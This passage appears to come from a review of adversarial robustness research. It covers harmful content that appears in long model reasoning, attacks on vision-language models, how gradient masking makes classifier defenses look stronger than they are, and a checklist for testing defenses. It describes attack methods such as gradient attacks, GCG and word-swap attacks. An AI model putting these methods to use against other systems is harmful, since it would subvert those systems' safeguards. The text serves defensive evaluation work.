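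The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure anywhere in the written reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. The share of cases without a failure fell from about 90% to below 20% for R1-Qwen-14B. They explain that every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If each token has a chance $p$ of doing so, the chance of at least one failure in $L$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^L$. When $p$ is 0.0001, the chance of a failure is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. These failures matter when an attacker can read the reasoning or when the model uses tools while it reasons, but they don't affect accuracy measured on the final answer.

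McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that reasoning helps only if the model can still interpret the attacked input. They start from Zaremba and colleagues' finding that more reasoning lowered the error rate of a version of o1 on altered images only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues compared three related image models with different amounts of adversarial training. They tested the models on 200 images, with 30 possible answers to each question. Other researchers had used surrogate models to alter the images, changing each pixel value by up to 16/255. Each cell gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

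| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning raised the accuracy of the model without adversarial training by 12.5 points on clean images but only 6.5 points on altered ones. The two models with adversarial training gained about as much on altered images as on clean ones. But with 200 images, the difference between a gain of 6.5 points and one of 9.5 could easily be chance. The benefit of adversarial training is much clearer. Without reasoning, it raised accuracy on altered images by 18 to 24 points. The two models with that training were 7.5 to 8 points less accurate on clean images than the model without it.

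Size didn't make up for the lack of adversarial training. On a harder version of the test with 1,000 possible answers, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 57% on clean images and 13% on altered ones. Reasoning raised these scores to 67.5% and 18%.

McDonald and colleagues also attacked the three related models directly with projected gradient descent, trying to make each model give a chosen wrong description of an object, such as "cube" for a ball. They repeated the correct description in the prompt and told the model to trust it over the image. With five repeats, the attack on Delta2 needed 63 steps instead of 25, while the attack on LLaVA-v1.5 needed 7 instead of 6. This test lengthened the prompt rather than the reasoning, so it supports their argument only indirectly.

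### How a defense can hide errors

A gradient attack can fail because the model has no nearby errors, or because the gradient doesn't lead to them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) describes gradient masking as a defense, intentional or not, that breaks attacks by making the gradient useless. The gradient may be almost zero or very noisy, or it may point in the wrong direction. An attacker who searches in another way can still find the errors.

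Raina and colleagues produced such an effect in their film-review classifier by dividing its scores by a small temperature $T$ before the softmax. Suppose the scores are 3 for "positive" and 1 for "negative". At $T = 1$, the probability of "positive" is 0.88. If a word swap narrows the gap between the scores from 2 to 1, the probability falls to 0.73, and the attacker keeps the swap. At $T = 0.1$, the same swap lowers the probability from 0.999999998 to 0.99995, a change the attacker can easily miss. But the temperature never changes which score is higher, so every text that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

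The attacker can fix this by rescaling the scores so that the classifier's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, searching for altered texts, and then testing those texts on the original classifier. The table shows accuracy under attack and includes BAE, a third word-replacement attack. Accuracy without an attack is 88.96% in every case.

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Overconfident classifier | Overconfident, scores rescaled by the attacker |
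|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% |

The overconfident classifier seemed up to three times as robust, but rescaling removed almost all of the gain. These attacks compare scores and don't compute gradients, so gradient-free attacks can fail for the same reason as gradient-based ones.

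Developers can cause this by accident. A detail of how one published adversarial training method adjusts the weights made the classifier almost 100% confident. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.54%, but only 18.36% after rescaling. Raina and colleagues got a real improvement by training at a very high temperature, which raised accuracy under TextFooler with rescaling from 18.79% to 26.83% and lowered clean accuracy by one point.

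Published image defenses have had similar problems. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defense had a "spiky" loss with many local minima, where a gradient search gets stuck. Two existing tests would have revealed the problem.

As in the tests by Chen and colleagues, written reasoning may have made the gradient less useful in the trained-vector attack on o1, because the model could write reasoning that differed from the fixed samples.

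### Rules for testing a defense

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists results to expect when a gradient attack works properly. The table adapts them and adds the rescaling test. A different result suggests that the attack is failing for reasons other than the model's robustness.

| What the evaluator tries | What should happen |
|---|---|
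| Many small steps instead of one large step | Accuracy under attack falls |
| More steps or more candidates | Accuracy falls further or levels off |
| A larger permitted change | Accuracy falls |
| No limit on the change | Accuracy falls to zero |
| An attack without gradients, under the same limits | It does less damage than the gradient attack |
| A transfer attack from a similar surrogate | It does less damage than the direct attack |
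| Rescaled scores during the search | Accuracy stays about the same |

An attack without a limit should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the entire input with one that the model labels differently. If accuracy stays above zero, the search is broken. The trained vectors passed this test on o1, where they succeeded nearly every time.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends comparing attacks on each example as well as on average. If a gradient-free attack often succeeds where the gradient attack fails, that is strong evidence of gradient masking. This test comes from work on images. On text, it applies only if both attacks can make the same edits with the same amount of computation, since SECA, which is gradient-free, beat GCG even on models with no defense.

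The same paper warns that attacks without gradients often fail against models that behave randomly, because the randomness hides the effect of each change. An evaluator can repeat each query and average the results. At least one attack should use only the model's labels, since extreme confidence doesn't affect the labels. A transfer attack can also reveal masking, but masking may still be present if the attack does poorly. When Raina and colleagues took attack texts made for the ordinary classifier and tried them on the accidentally overconfident one, they exposed only part of the false gain.

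A defense that passes all these tests may still fail against an attack absent from its training, as the classifiers trained on suffixes did when GCG put its tokens at the start. Evaluators should therefore include attacks that violate the defense's assumptions. They should also measure clean accuracy in the same format as accuracy under attack.
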